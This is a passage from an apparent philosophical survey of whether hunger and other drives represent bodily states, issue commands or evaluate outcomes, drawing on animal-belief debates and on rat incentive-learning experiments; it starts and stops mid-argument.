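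These objections count heavily against the authority claim, but the directive view of hunger does not need it. On Millikan's theory, hunger can mean "eat" in a baby or a dog that accepts no authority. Matthen notes that many philosophers call any motivating state an imperative if it does not describe how things are. He thinks hunger is a desire, which would also be an imperative in this looser sense.

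### Both at once, or one after the other

Millikan thinks some representations describe and direct at the same time. She calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. For example, a shout of "Fire!" tells people what is happening and gets them out of the building. If hunger is one of these representations, its content would be something like "energy is low, so eat".

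This looks like an obvious compromise. The descriptive half would explain how we can use hunger as a sign, and the directive half would explain why it moves us. According to Kononova, several philosophers had mentioned the idea with approval, but nobody had defended it at length for drives.

She rejects the two-sided view. In her view, it inherits the problems of both simple theories without combining their strengths, and adds some problems of its own. Some of the problems clearly do carry over. The descriptive half of hunger before lunch would still be false, and nausea would still need one command to cover both refusing food and vomiting. But her main complaint against the descriptive view was that a report doesn't motivate, and a directive half seems to supply the missing motivation. The two-sided view of hunger therefore looks better than she allows, provided that its descriptive half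 is about something hunger actually tracks.

Kononova traces the failure of all three theories to one assumption, that a drive is a single representation with a single layer of content. She recommends an account with several layers, which she only sketches. In hunger, for example, one state might represent the condition of the body, and a second state that depends on the first might direct the animal to eat. Either state could then occur without the other. A hormone injection might produce only the second, and the cancer patients who have no appetite might have only the first.

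It is hard to say how the layers fit together. Kononova considers an arrangement in which a special system takes in reports about the body and puts out urges. Damage to a single system of this kind should disturb several drives together. But people with pica have abnormal urges to eat, people with a rare indifference to pain lack the urge to protect themselves, and the two conditions do not occur together. That suggests several urge systems, and she finds the arrangement too cumbersome to be attractive.

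More layers also make it easier to assign content to any feeling. In a comment on Klein's first post, another reader asked what rules there are for assigning content to feelings, since different philosophers assign different contents to the same feeling. Klein replied that one looks at what the state does in the body and where it breaks down, and tries to give a coherent account. By that standard, there is a good case that hunger has directive content, because its clearest effect is to get the animal to eat. The case for a descriptive layer depends on finding something that hunger reliably tracks, and low energy is not a good candidate.

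### "Less of this" and "less of me"

Kononova leaves out valence, the pleasant or unpleasant side of a drive. Valence is central to aversion, because most people mind nausea for how bad it feels.

David Armstrong proposed in the 1960s that pain involves perceiving a disturbance in the body and wanting that perception to stop. Martínez (2010), in *Imperative Content and the Painfulness of Pain*, objects that adding a desire does not make a perception unpleasant. If someone were wired to want to stop seeing their injured foot as soon as they saw the injury, the sight might still not feel unpleasant in the way that pain does.

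Martínez holds that the unpleasantness of a pain consists in a command that is part of the pain's content. Barlassina and Hayward (2019), in *More of me! Less of me!*, explain his view with the example of George, whose right hand is under scalding water. Part of George's pain describes a burning disturbance in his hand, and another part commands him to end that disturbance. The command is roughly "less of this", where "this" is whatever is happening in the hand. In nausea, it would be the upset in the stomach. Because commands function to get people to act, the theory explains why an unpleasant feeling moves George without any further desire.

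Barlassina and Hayward use hunger and itches as counterexamples to this. They accept that hunger has the content "eat" and an itch the content "scratch". These are commands about the body and the world, like George's, but hunger and itches do not always feel bad. So a command to do something about the body is not enough to make a feeling unpleasant.

Martínez could reply that only commands to *remove* something feel bad, whereas "eat" is a command to do something. But one could equally describe hunger as a command to remove an emptiness, so he would need an independent reason to prefer one description to the other.

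Barlassina and Hayward propose that an unpleasant experience commands "less of me", where "me" is the experience itself, and that a pleasant one commands "more of me". They think this captures what is special about unpleasantness. The sight of an apple moves me to reach for it only if I want an apple, whereas misery moves me to be rid of it just because it feels bad. Klein tentatively suggests something similar in his last chapter. According to Bain, Klein proposes that a pain is unpleasant when the person who has it commands herself not to have it.

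A command about an experience may seem too sophisticated for most animals. Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, notes that valence is probably present in every creature that can learn what is good or bad for it, including snails, and few people think that snails have thoughts about their own minds. But he doesn't think this refutes the theory, because the "me" in the command could pick out the experience much as a pointing finger would, without the animal having any concept of experience.

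Carruthers is more confident in the example of a gruesome road accident. The sight is horrible, so on Barlassina and Hayward's theory its valence should command less of it and people should look away, but they stare. Barlassina and Hayward could answer that stronger motives can outweigh an unpleasant feeling, as they allow when a marathon runner keeps going despite the pain, and that curiosity might do the same at the roadside. But Carruthers says the horror itself draws attention to the scene, which their theory does not obviously explain.

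### Badness and value

A third group of theories treats unpleasantness as an evaluation. Michael Tye holds that an unpleasant pain is an experience that represents damage to the body *as bad*. Bain also defends a version of this view, as does Brian Cutter in work with Tye. The view gives a simple account of why people try to get rid of pain, since they experience something bad.

Martínez argues that this account clashes with the theory of content that Tye himself favours, at least once we fill that theory in with evolution:

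1. A state represents whatever it was useful for the animal's ancestors to detect.
2. It was useful to detect damage because damage tends to do further harm.
3. So a state that represents damage already represents it as harmful.
4. In that case, the feeling that something is damaged and the feeling that it is bad should not come apart.
5. But they do. Martínez cites findings that morphine reduces the unpleasantness of pain at lower doses than it takes to reduce the sensation, and that hypnosis can also change one more than the other.

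The third step is doubtful. A smoke detector is useful because smoke tends to come from fire, but it detects smoke, not fire. Even if every state that represents damage also represented harm, the body might have a second state that represents how bad the harm is, and morphine might act mainly on that second state.

Carruthers extends the evaluative view from pain to all valence. He holds that a pleasant or unpleasant feeling represents the degree to which something is good or bad for the animal, and that the animal needs no concept of goodness for this. He compares this representation to the rough sense of number that lets many animals tell more from fewer without counting.

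Carruthers's best evidence comes from learning. Before a person eats an apple, their brain predicts how good it will be. If the apple is better than expected, the stored value of apples rises a little, and if it is worse, the value falls. Aversion can change much faster. A person who eats chicken salad and wakes up vomiting may be unable to bear eating chicken for weeks, because a single episode has given it a strongly negative value. Carruthers argues that valence plays this part in learning only because it carries information about what is good and bad for the animal, so on most current theories of content, that is what it represents.

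He concludes that defenders of "less of me" must accept at least a two-sided view, on which valence describes as well as commands, and must then show why the command is needed. He thinks nothing in the science of learning or decision making requires a command. In *Pleasure and Desire*, a post about his 2025 book, he says that valence plays a part in nearly all decisions.

He also argues that commands should be located near the brain areas that plan movement, whereas valence depends mostly on other regions, including the orbitofrontal cortex behind the eyes. This argument is less convincing, because the AgRP neurons of the mouse are among the best candidates for a directive state, and they are in the hypothalamus, far from the areas that plan movement.

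The old objection to reports also applies to the evaluative view. If a statement that energy is low doesn't move anyone, it is unclear why a statement that something is bad should. Carruthers accepts that valence moves us only indirectly, by influencing decisions and drawing attention to whatever has the value, but he sees no reason to think its influence must be more direct. Feelings usually come with urges, such as the urge to run from a bear, but he holds that the urge and the valence are separate effects of the same appraisal. If the same is true of hunger, the urge to eat could be a command and the unpleasantness of a pang could be an evaluation.

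### Pleasant hunger

Matthen argues against the idea that hunger is an unpleasant condition that we eat to end. His example is the hunger of someone looking forward to a holiday feast, which can be pleasant. He also imagines an animal that is always hungry and eats all the time, much as it breathes. Hunger still makes this animal eat, even though eating never makes it less hungry.

This example is consistent with hunger meaning either "energy is low" or "eat", because neither describes how hunger feels. But neither explains why hunger before the feast is pleasant. Suppose that a guest's train breaks down on the way and she realises that she will miss the feast. The change in her prospects makes her hunger miserable, though she is as short of energy as she was five minutes earlier and still has the urge to eat.

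On Barlassina and Hayward's view, the guest's pleasant hunger would command both "more of me" and "eat", even though eating would end the hunger. This has some plausibility, since people do turn down a snack at five o'clock to be properly hungry at eight. But when the food arrives, they eat it and don't usually feel torn. It seems more natural to say that the pleasure belongs to the thought of the feast and not to the hunger. Barlassina and Hayward could accept this, since they already allow that hunger is sometimes neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

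Carruthers's account explains the case most easily. People decide partly by imagining outcomes and reacting to them, and the imagined feast has a high positive value. Hunger raises that value, just as the same meal is worth more to a hungrier animal in Keramati and Gutkin's model. When the train stops, the guest instead imagines an evening without dinner, which has a negative value. But this explanation makes pleasant hunger depend on a thought of food, so it would not apply to a newborn.

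### Pain that does not bother the patient

People with pain asymbolia, a rare result of damage to the brain's insula, say that they feel pain but do nothing to avoid it. Klein describes something similar from when he broke his ankle at thirteen. After a morphine injection, he still felt the pain but no longer cared about it.

This is a hard case for a theory on which pain is only a command. Klein answers that the pain is still a command, but the patient has stopped accepting the body's authority, so the command has no force. He supports this with reports that asymbolic patients are also indifferent to loud noises, a raised hammer and an approaching truck. They seem to have stopped caring about their bodies in general, not just about pain.

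If so, hunger should also stop motivating them, because on Klein's theory it depends on the same authority. Kononova says that their other drives motivate them as usual. Klein could distinguish caring about injury from caring about nourishment, but then the body would have one authority for pain and another for hunger, and the idea would explain much less. Bain adds that Klein explains the felt location of a pain partly by the patient's care for that part of the body. Patients who lack this care should therefore be unable to say where it hurts, and there is no evidence of that.

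Theories that separate sensation from valence have less trouble. Martínez, Barlassina and Hayward, and Carruthers can all say that the patient has the sensation of pain without the part that makes it unpleasant, although they disagree about whether that part is a command or an evaluation. They still need to explain the patients' indifference to threats such as hammers and trucks. Carruthers may be able to explain it, because he places negative valence partly in the insula, and damage there could make both threats and pains seem less bad. The patients' normal appetite is unsurprising if hunger can make people eat without feeling bad.

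### Wanting a feeling to stop

All these theories explain feelings by what they represent. Many philosophers also explain pleasure by desire, and say that ice cream tastes pleasant because the person eating it wants the experience of tasting it. Kinakin (2026), in *Why representationalists can't be desire theorists (and vice versa)*, argues that these two views are inconsistent.

Kinakin first supposes that a feeling is nothing more than what it represents. If so, when I try to attend to my experience of honey, I should find only the sweetness of the honey. Philosophers call this the transparency of experience. But if the ice cream is pleasant because I am getting an experience I want, I must be directly aware of the experience itself, which transparency rules out. One could say that I merely *believe* I am having the experience I want, but Kinakin finds it implausible that pleasure could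 consist in such a belief.

Some philosophers hold both of the conflicting views. Kinakin says that Cutter, Tye and Bain treat the unpleasantness of pain as a representation and then appeal to a desire to explain why people want it to stop. In a second paper, *Why Intentionalists Can't Take Painkillers*, he argues that they have no good alternative. A painkiller doesn't heal a sprained ankle, so the person who takes one is trying to change the experience. If experience is transparent, it is hard to see how she could be aware of the experience itself.

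Kinakin also rejects the idea that an unpleasant experience represents *itself* as bad, because the experience would then not be transparent. The same reasoning would rule out the command "less of me". This may be too strict, because transparency limits what a person can attend to, and a command might concern an experience the person isn't attending to. If "me" works like a pointing finger, as Carruthers suggests, the command could set off a search for relief in an animal that never notices its own experiences.

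The difficulty is narrower for hunger. Kinakin's argument applies to someone who takes an appetite suppressant to get rid of her pangs, because she wants to change how she feels. But someone who makes a sandwich because he is hungry may want only to eat it.

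## What a hungry animal wants

When a dog empties its bowl, it has food, it eats, nutrients enter its blood, any discomfort fades, and it will probably live a little longer. If hunger is for something, it could be for any of these five. They nearly always come together, so a dog that wanted only one of them would run to its bowl just as fast whichever one it was.

Saying that the dog wants food doesn't help much, because it doesn't specify what the dog wants to happen. Plato's remark that thirst is for drink has the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of Nora, who wants tea. Presumably she wants to drink some soon, not just to own a cup of it or to drink one years from now. Likewise, an owl that wants a vole most likely wants to eat one soon. Some philosophers say that Nora just wants tea, partly because they doubt that animals can grasp whole states of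 affairs. But even they need some way to distinguish an owl that gets its vole from one that only sees a vole behind glass.

In less ordinary cases, the five come apart:

| Case | Food | Eating | Nutrients | Relief | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A normal meal | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A squirrel buries a nut | yes | no | no | no | not yet |
| Swallowed food drains away | yes | yes | no | little | no |
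| Nutrients enter through a vein | no | no | yes | unclear | yes |
| A drug removes the appetite | no | no | no | yes | no |
| A condemned prisoner's last meal | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

Even in such cases, the behaviour may fit more than one account of what the animal wants. A rat that drinks saccharin solution may want something sweet, or it may want nourishment and mistake the sweetness for a sign of it. Bennett (1991) argues that we can infer what an animal wants from its behaviour only if we know what it thinks, and what it thinks only if we know what it wants.

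### Eating without nutrients, and sugar without taste

In sham feeding, a surgeon makes an opening in an animal's gullet or stomach so that food drains out before the body can absorb it. Ivan Pavlov used the method on dogs in the nineteenth century, and later researchers used it on rats. The animals eat far more than a normal meal and may keep eating for hours.

For Russell, a behaviour's purpose is the result that ends it. Sham-fed rats keep eating the food they have, so by his definition their hunger is for neither food nor eating. That conclusion seems hasty. A woman who wants to dance doesn't stop after the first step, and a rat may want to eat and be getting what it wants for as long as the tube stays open. Sham feeding shows that tasting and swallowing aren't enough to end a meal, but not that the rat wants nutrients. If the rat wanted them and could tell that none were arriving, we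 might expect it to leave the spout and look elsewhere.

The dogs that received a full day's calories through a vein kept eating, so nutrients in the blood are not enough to stop an animal from eating either.

Beeler, McCutcheon and Cao (2012), in *Taste uncoupled from nutrition fails to sustain the reinforcing properties of food*, compared the effects of taste and nutrition on appetite. Taste alone made animals prefer a food and consume more of it. But food without nutritional value was a much weaker reward, and the animals did not come to work more for it the way they did for sucrose.

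In *Food reward in the absence of taste receptor signaling* (2008), De Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues tested mice that could not taste sweetness because they lacked TRPM5, a protein that taste cells need to signal it. The mice still came to prefer sucrose, and the sugar activated their dopamine system, which is central to reward. *Tasteless Food Reward* (2008), a commentary in the same journal, *Neuron*, attributes the preference solely to the calories.

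*Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar* reports a later version with a better control. On alternate days, sweet-blind mice drank sucrose on one side of the cage and sucralose, a sweetener without calories, on the other. Afterwards, two control groups showed preferences of 70 and 79 per cent for the sucrose side. Sweet-blind mice that also lacked one group of cells in the hypothalamus showed no preference, at 50 per cent.

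These mice may not have learned about calories as such. *Dietary sugars*, a review, cites a study in which sweet-blind mice learned to prefer glucose but not fructose, although the two sugars supply about the same energy. The mice may also have been able to taste some sugars, since *Transient receptor potential (TRP) channels as drug targets* notes that some tasting of glucose does not depend on TRPM5. Still, the experiments are strong evidence against the view that food attracts an animal only through its taste.

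Taste matters as well. In *Ablation of TRPM5 in Mice Results in Reduced Body Weight Gain*, normal female mice on a high-fat diet ate 16 kilocalories a day, and 18 when they could also have chocolate balls. Mice without TRPM5 ate 13 either way. They ate 3 kilocalories of chocolate a day, compared with 9 for normal mice.

The sweet-blind mice learned to go to one side of the cage, which doesn't show that they wanted calories. The sugar's effects after swallowing may have trained them to drink there, in which case all they wanted was to drink from that spout. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity*, a philosophical paper on why animals explore, distinguishes hunger's function, which is to get nutrients into an animal, from what the hungry animal is trying to do. An animal can be hungry without having nutrients in mind as its goal. It may only be trying to eat the particular thing in front of it, or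 it may only have an urge to make the movements of eating.

Survival is the least plausible answer to what the animal itself wants. It helps explain why hunger evolved, but a mouse can hardly want to survive without some grasp of death, and a condemned prisoner can be hungry for a last meal he knows won't save him. Relief from hunger is also a poor answer, because the mice whose hunger neurons researchers had stimulated still ate heartily after the stimulation stopped. The best answer for an experienced animal is probably that it wants to eat the kinds of things it recognises as food. This doesn't apply to a newborn, which hasn't yet learned to recognise anything as food.

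### What Fido believes about the bone

Some philosophers have thought that if we can't say exactly what an animal has in mind, it has nothing in mind. Stich (1979) gives the best-known example for this argument in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, though he does not accept the conclusion.

He begins with the case for animal beliefs. An organism that goes without food acquires a desire for food. If a dog with this desire believes there is a meaty bone in the next room, it may come to want to go there, unless it also believes it will get an electric shock on the way. We explain people's behaviour in the same way. Given how closely we are related to other mammals, it would be odd if beliefs and desires explained why a man goes to the refrigerator for a beer but not why a dog goes to its dish.

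Against this, we seem unable to state anything that a dog believes. Suppose that Fido watches his master bury a meaty bone in the yard and then paws at the spot. We would naturally say he believes there is a bone there, but he knows nothing about where bones come from or what they do in a body. He would show no interest in a whale's collarbone, and a plastic bone coated in flavoured soy protein might fool him. Nobody could explain the difference to him. We would not say that a *person* so ignorant of bones had beliefs about them. The same problem arises with meat, yards and burying.

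David Armstrong thought that we only need more research to find out how a dog thinks of the things it has beliefs about. When we say that the dog believes his master is at the door, the words "master" and "door" pick out what the belief is about without capturing how the dog thinks of them. Armstrong thought animal psychologists might discover that in a few generations. Stich replies by imagining that they have succeeded and have a complete list of the shapes, textures and chemical properties that make Fido treat something as a bone. Stich argues that we still couldn't say Fido believes an object with those properties is in front of him, since he knows no geometry or chemistry.

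In Stich's view, more facts about dogs won't help, because we can put a belief into words only if the believer shares many of our other beliefs. He takes this, with a small change, from Donald Davidson, who required the believer to have a background of true beliefs rather than beliefs like ours. Davidson asked whether some ancient people really believed that the earth was flat, since they may not have been thinking of the earth at all if they had no idea that it was a large, cool body circling a hot star.

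So Fido has states that work like beliefs but that we cannot put into words. Stich says that if we call them beliefs, we have no clear way to call them true or false, but if we refuse, we would have to say that a scientist of the distant future, with theories unlike any of ours, believes nothing either. He concludes that our ordinary concept of belief does not settle the matter, and ends by paraphrasing his young son: "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't." *Why believe in contentless beliefs?* argues for accepting such states as beliefs because the most basic kind of believing has no content in animals or in us.

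Davidson went further than Stich and denied that animals without language have beliefs at all. His main argument concerns surprise. If I think there is a coin in my pocket and find the pocket empty, I am surprised, which means I notice that my belief was false. Davidson thought that a creature that could never notice this would have no beliefs. Noticing it requires the concept of a belief, and he thought a creature gets this concept only by interpreting what others say. He admitted that he could not prove this last step.

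The earlier step also looks weak. If somebody digs up the bone while Fido is indoors, Fido will paw at the spot, find nothing, and start sniffing elsewhere. He has corrected his information about the bone, but it isn't obvious that he must also think of himself as having been wrong.

### Frey: needs without desires

The philosopher R. G. Frey applied this kind of reasoning directly to what animals want. His *Interests and Rights* (1980) argues roughly as follows:

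1. To have an interest in something, a creature must be able to want it.
2. To want something, a creature must believe that it lacks it. Frey wants a Gutenberg Bible because he believes that his collection lacks one.
3. To believe something is to believe that a certain sentence is true, here "My collection lacks a Gutenberg Bible."
4. Only a creature with language can believe that a sentence is true.
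5. Animals have no language.
6. So animals have no beliefs, no desires and, in this sense, no interests.

According to Frey, a hungry dog still needs food, but only as a tractor needs oil. In an extract from the book in Animal Ethics' *R. G. Frey on Animal Suffering* (2008), he insists that animals are conscious and can suffer, but says they lack the "reflective awareness" with which we recognise our experiences as our own. So on his view a hungry dog can need food and have an unpleasant feeling without wanting anything.

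The second premise fits book collectors better than hungry animals. A collector wants a particular Bible because he believes his collection lacks it, but a hungry dog doesn't seem to need to believe that its stomach is empty in order to want food. Frey considers whether a dog might simply want a bone, without any belief, and asks whether it would be aware of that desire. If it were aware, it would have the self-awareness that he denies to animals. If it were not, all its desires would be unconscious, and he could make little sense of such a creature.

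But feeling a desire is different from being aware *that* one has it. A dog can feel drawn to a bone without also thinking that it wants one. Frey allows that a dog can be in pain without thinking of the pain as its own, so he needs a reason why desire should be different.

In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), Tom Regan disputes the third premise. If nobody could believe anything before having language, he argues, no child could learn to talk. To learn the word "ball", a child must connect it with the thing her parent is holding up, so she must already believe that something is there. Two people who share no language can also both believe that it is raining, and it is hard to see which sentence they both believe to be true.

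Regan also replies to Stich. He thinks having a concept is a matter of degree, so Fido can have part of our concept of a bone. Part of what we believe about bones is that they satisfy certain desires, such as the desire for a certain flavour, and Fido's choices suggest that he believes this too. This is a sensible reply about the *belief*, but it assumes that Fido desires something in particular, which Frey denies. We also can't use it to find out what hunger is for, because it explains what Fido thinks of bones in terms of what he wants.

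### Coarse content

Carruthers, in *On Being Simple Minded*, replies more directly to the demand for exact words. When an ape fishes for termites, we can say *of* the termites that she believes they are in the mound and wants to eat them. We can say this even if we may hesitate to say that she believes the mound contains termites, because she may not distinguish termites from ants. Carruthers thinks Davidson's argument assumes that a thought is real only if somebody else could also think it and put it into a sentence. But Einstein may have had thoughts that nobody else could follow, and they would still have been real.

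This is close to Armstrong's proposal, and Stich could repeat that it doesn't tell us what the ape believes in her own terms. Carruthers can accept that, because he requires only that the ape have separate states of belief and desire, each with a structure that affects what that state does, whether or not English has a sentence for them.

Starzak and Newen take up the same dispute in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *What it means when animals have beliefs* (2020), their criteria for belief concern how an animal uses information. The animal should be able to use the same information for different motivations, such as using the information that food is available to eat it or to hide it. It should also be able to process parts of the information separately and recombine them in new ways.

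An experiment Carruthers describes seems to meet this last requirement. Rats found food in two rooms of a maze, one small and dark, the other large and white. The next day, outside the maze, they got food in another large white room and a shock in another small dark one. Back in the maze, they went straight to the white room, although they had never been shocked in the maze's dark one. A rat can do this without sharing our concept of food.

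The content of hunger can be coarse without being empty. A shopping list that says "fish" leaves open whether to buy cod or haddock, but a shopper who comes home with soap has still failed. Hunger is a harder case because, while cod and haddock both satisfy the list, saccharin would satisfy a rat's hunger only if that hunger is for eating something sweet rather than for nutrients, and there may be no fact about which it is for. But a bowl of porridge would satisfy the hunger on both readings and a pebble on neither, so uncertainty about saccharin does not show that the hunger has no object. Showing that it has one still requires the kind of evidence that Ward and others look for.

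### Wants and interests

Much of this dispute was about how people should treat animals. Feinberg (1974), in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, argued that only a being with interests can have rights, because nothing else can be protected for its own sake. The Taj Mahal is precious and we should look after it, but not for its own sake. He thought interests consist of desires and aims, which require beliefs or at least some primitive expectation. He believed that many higher animals meet this condition and that plants do not.

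Plants need water, but Feinberg distinguishes two senses of "need". A thing may need something in order to do what it does, as a car needs petrol to run, or because going without would be bad *for it*, as a child needs a good meal. He thinks trees have needs only in the first sense. When we say that a bush flourishes, we often mean that it suits us. For example, gardeners pinch off dead flowers to get more blooms, which stops the bush from producing seeds as it naturally would.

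Feinberg is less clear about drives. When he explains why mere things lack interests, he lists what they are missing, including unconscious drives and even "latent tendencies, direction of growth, and natural fulfillments". A tree might be said to have all of these. A few pages later he sets a higher standard. He says that if a creature came into existence already "wound up" to pursue something, that propensity would not be a desire, and neither would "longings for one knows not what". A newborn's first hunger looks like this. By Feinberg's standard the baby does not yet want milk, though going without it would be bad for the baby.

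Basing interests on feeling would avoid this result. According to Sagoff's *Animal Liberation and Environmental Ethics*, Peter Singer holds that only a being with experiences such as pleasure or pain has interests in the full sense. On that view Frey's argument matters much less, because Frey grants that animals suffer, and a starving dog's misery counts whether or not the dog wants anything.

What the animal wants matters a great deal to other philosophers. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, defends the theory that a person's life goes well to the extent that her desires are satisfied, but he counts only desires for things that genuinely attract her. He discusses Warren Quinn's example of a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees but gains nothing by doing so. On this theory, if hunger were only a disposition of that kind, satisfying it would do an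 animal no good beyond what the food did for its body. Carruthers, in *Sympathy and subjectivity*, argues that the most basic mental harm is the frustration of a desire, even in a creature with no conscious feelings. Suppose that a vet feeds a dog entirely through a vein and leaves its bowl empty. The dog has what it wants if its hunger is for nutrients, but if its hunger is for eating, the vet is frustrating its desire even while meeting all its needs.

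## Whether hunger is a desire

A desire is a state that represents an outcome and moves the animal to bring it about. The woman who buys fish for tomorrow's guests has a desire. Hunger might be a desire to eat, or it might be a bodily condition that makes an animal desire particular foods without being a desire itself. Experiments on rats bear on this question, because a hungry rat that knows how to get food does not always try harder to get it than a full one.

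### Schroeder: a passing desire for balance

In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), Timothy Schroeder argues that to desire something is for one's brain to treat it as a reward, and that rewards drive a certain kind of learning. Desires usually lead to action, but on his theory that is not what makes them desires, so a farmer can desire rain even though nothing she does will bring it.

According to Matthen, Schroeder considers hunger a "fleeting desire" rather than a basic one, and derives it from a standing desire to keep the body's energy at a set level. The standing desire is always present, and it produces a desire to eat whenever the animal needs food to maintain that level. A rat presumably has no thoughts about its energy level, so Schroeder attributes the standing desire to its hypothalamus. He defends this by saying that parts of an animal can represent things too.

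Satisfying a derived desire is not rewarding in itself. If I want a train ticket only so that I can visit my sister, the visit is the reward. So if a hungry animal wants food only to restore its balance, the return to balance should reward it rather than the eating. Matthen finds this hard to believe, because food and sweets clearly reward people and rats, while blood sugar recovers only after a delay.

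The evidence is more mixed than Schroeder suggests. The mice that could not taste sweetness came to prefer sucrose because of its effects after they swallowed it, roughly as he would expect, but hungry rats worked little or not at all for nutrients they could not taste. Neither the taste of food nor its later effect is quite the same as a return to a set level.

### Matthen: a desire to eat

Matthen thinks that hunger is a desire to eat and that it does not derive from any other desire. He uses two definitions:

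- *Desire and choice.* A desire for an outcome is a state that represents the outcome in such a way that simply being in the state gives one a reason to bring it about. Other reasons can outweigh this one.
- *Desire and learning.* An underived desire for an outcome is a state that makes an action rewarding if the action leads to that outcome. The animal then learns to do the same thing when it is in that state in similar circumstances.

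He adapts the definition about learning from Schroeder. Most animals do not reason, so for them he changes "gives a reason" to "motivates".

Hunger seems to fit both. If Matthen notices at one o'clock that he is hungry, he eats without needing a further reason. If he is due to examine a PhD student at one o'clock, he puts lunch off without much trouble, just as a trained dog waits for permission to eat. As for learning, if he is hungry in a strange city, wanders down an obscure street and finds something delicious, he will be more likely to take that street the next time he is hungry there.

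He also describes four marks of hunger. One is that it motivates on its own, as when his dog eats from its bowl without knowing what eating will do for it.

He says that to feel hungry is to be hungry. This requires no shortage of energy or other condition, so the volunteers who received ghrelin were really hungry. But he also says that a person can be too absorbed in something to notice hunger, and that a bored person who suddenly wants to eat isn't hungry, because the hormones that normally produce hunger did not cause the wish. By the end, he treats hunger as a feeling with a certain hormonal cause, so a similar feeling with a different cause would not count.

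Hunger also belongs to the whole self. We say "I am hungry", not "my stomach is hungry", whereas we feel a pain or an itch in a particular part of the body. Matthen imagines someone connected to another person's muscles and joints, who might feel a knee bend and wrongly take it for her own. But if another person's body somehow made her hungry, she herself would still be hungry. Klein, who thinks of hunger as a command, objects to calling it a desire because it comes to us unbidden, while desires are products of reasoning. Matthen replies that although we don't arrive at hunger by reasoning, we do reason from it.

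Finally, hunger gives a person an urge to do one kind of thing, which is to eat, while a sad person may mourn, seek solitude or become absorbed in work.

Matthen also asks why evolution would give animals a desire to eat when a report on the state of the body, combined with a general desire to stay healthy, might be enough. He answers that desires let an animal's needs compete for control of what it does. An animal that travels for its food needs this competition because it cannot forage, rest and defend itself all at once, whereas a barnacle takes what the water brings and never has to choose between feeding and hiding. Desires also let the traveling animal learn where and when to look for food.

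He thinks hunger would work badly as a report because there is no single fact for it to report. The time of day can make a person hungry, and so can a good smell, the prospect of company, or even a mistaken belief that the last meal was smaller than usual. These situations have little in common except that they are good times to eat. Sight can be neutral because we use what we see for many purposes. Knowing the layout of a living room, for example, helps with both walking through it and decorating it. Appetite has only one use, so it can motivate us directly.

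This is a good argument against hunger as a report of low energy, but a weaker one for hunger as a desire. A signal that now is a good time to eat could also work by making food more valuable to the animal, and the animal's desires for particular foods could then motivate it to eat.

### Rats that have to learn what food is worth

An adult rat that presses a lever may expect a pellet and want it, or it may press out of habit. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes a way to tell the two apart, which Adams and Dickinson reported in 1981. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenters later let the rats eat the same kind of pellets, then made them ill with an injection of lithium chloride. When the rats got the lever back, they pressed it less than rats whose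 illness had not followed the pellets.

The lever delivered nothing during this test. Psychologists call this testing in extinction, and it matters because the rats had no chance to discover that pressing now brought them something nasty. They must have used what they already knew about the lever and what they had since learned about the pellets. A bare habit of pressing would not have changed. (After very long training, rats often do keep pressing regardless.)

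The same method can show what happens when hunger or thirst changes. *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992) summarises a 1988 study in which Dickinson and Dawson taught hungry rats to press a lever and pull a chain. One action brought a sugar solution and the other food pellets. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and tested them in extinction, with no rewards delivered. The rats preferred the action that had brought the solution, but only if they had previously had both the solution and the pellets while thirsty.

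Bernard Balleine found the same pattern with hunger alone in 1992. In one experiment, rats learned to press a lever for an unfamiliar food while they were full. Making them hungry had no detectable effect on how fast they pressed in extinction, when the lever no longer delivered food. But rats that had eaten the new food while hungry, away from the lever, pressed significantly more when they were tested hungry.

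By contrast, rats that had learned to press while hungry kept pressing just as fast when they were full, unless they had previously eaten the pellets while full. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues replicated this in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*. Dickinson and Balleine call the process incentive learning, because the animal has to learn how much a food or drink is worth in a given state by consuming it in that state.

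The clearest numbers come from Lopez and colleagues' own experiments, which were on thirst. They used 32 rats and two rewards, a sugar solution and a solution of maltodextrin, a starchy carbohydrate. Each rat first drank its solution several times, either always after 22.5 hours without water or always on days with free access to water. All the rats then learned to press a lever for the solution while thirsty. In the final test, half were still thirsty and half had drunk as much water as they liked.

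| Earlier drank the solution when | Tested when | Presses in the test, as a share of the last training session |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |

The rats in the third row were no longer thirsty, yet they pressed at least as much as the thirsty ones. Only the rats in the last row, which already knew what the solution was like when they weren't thirsty, pressed reliably less than the others.

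Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999), in *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, ran the reverse experiment with 28 rats that had learned to press a lever while they had plenty of water. Thirst raised their pressing only if they had previously drunk the solution while thirsty. When the lever began to deliver the solution again, all the thirsty rats pressed much more than the others, whether or not they had had that experience. So thirst had made the solution rewarding for all of them, but the rats that had never drunk it while thirsty could not know this until they tasted it.

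General excitement cannot explain this. In a further experiment, each rat had two levers for two different drinks, and had tasted only one of the drinks while thirsty. When tested thirsty, the rats pressed the lever for that drink more than the other. The results also count against Hull's theory, according to which more drive should immediately strengthen an existing habit of pressing.

Similarly, the weanling rats did not look for water until they had drunk some while dehydrated. Adult animals have already eaten most of their usual foods while hungry, so the need for incentive learning is rarely apparent outside a laboratory.

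### Butlin's inference

Butlin concludes from work of this kind that hunger is not a desire. His *Why Hunger is not a Desire* (2017) sharply distinguishes desires from basic drives, much as Kim Sterelny distinguishes preferences from drives. In Matthen's summary, Butlin thinks that hunger changes what an animal finds rewarding and so affects action less directly than a desire does. Similarly, a change in the exchange rate can make a holiday in Japan more attractive, but it is not a desire to go there.

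One can set out the reasoning roughly like this:

1. A desire for an outcome moves an animal to do what it knows will bring that outcome about.
2. The rats in Balleine's experiment knew that the lever brought food.
3. Becoming hungry did not make them press more.
4. They pressed more only if they had learned what that food was worth when they were hungry.
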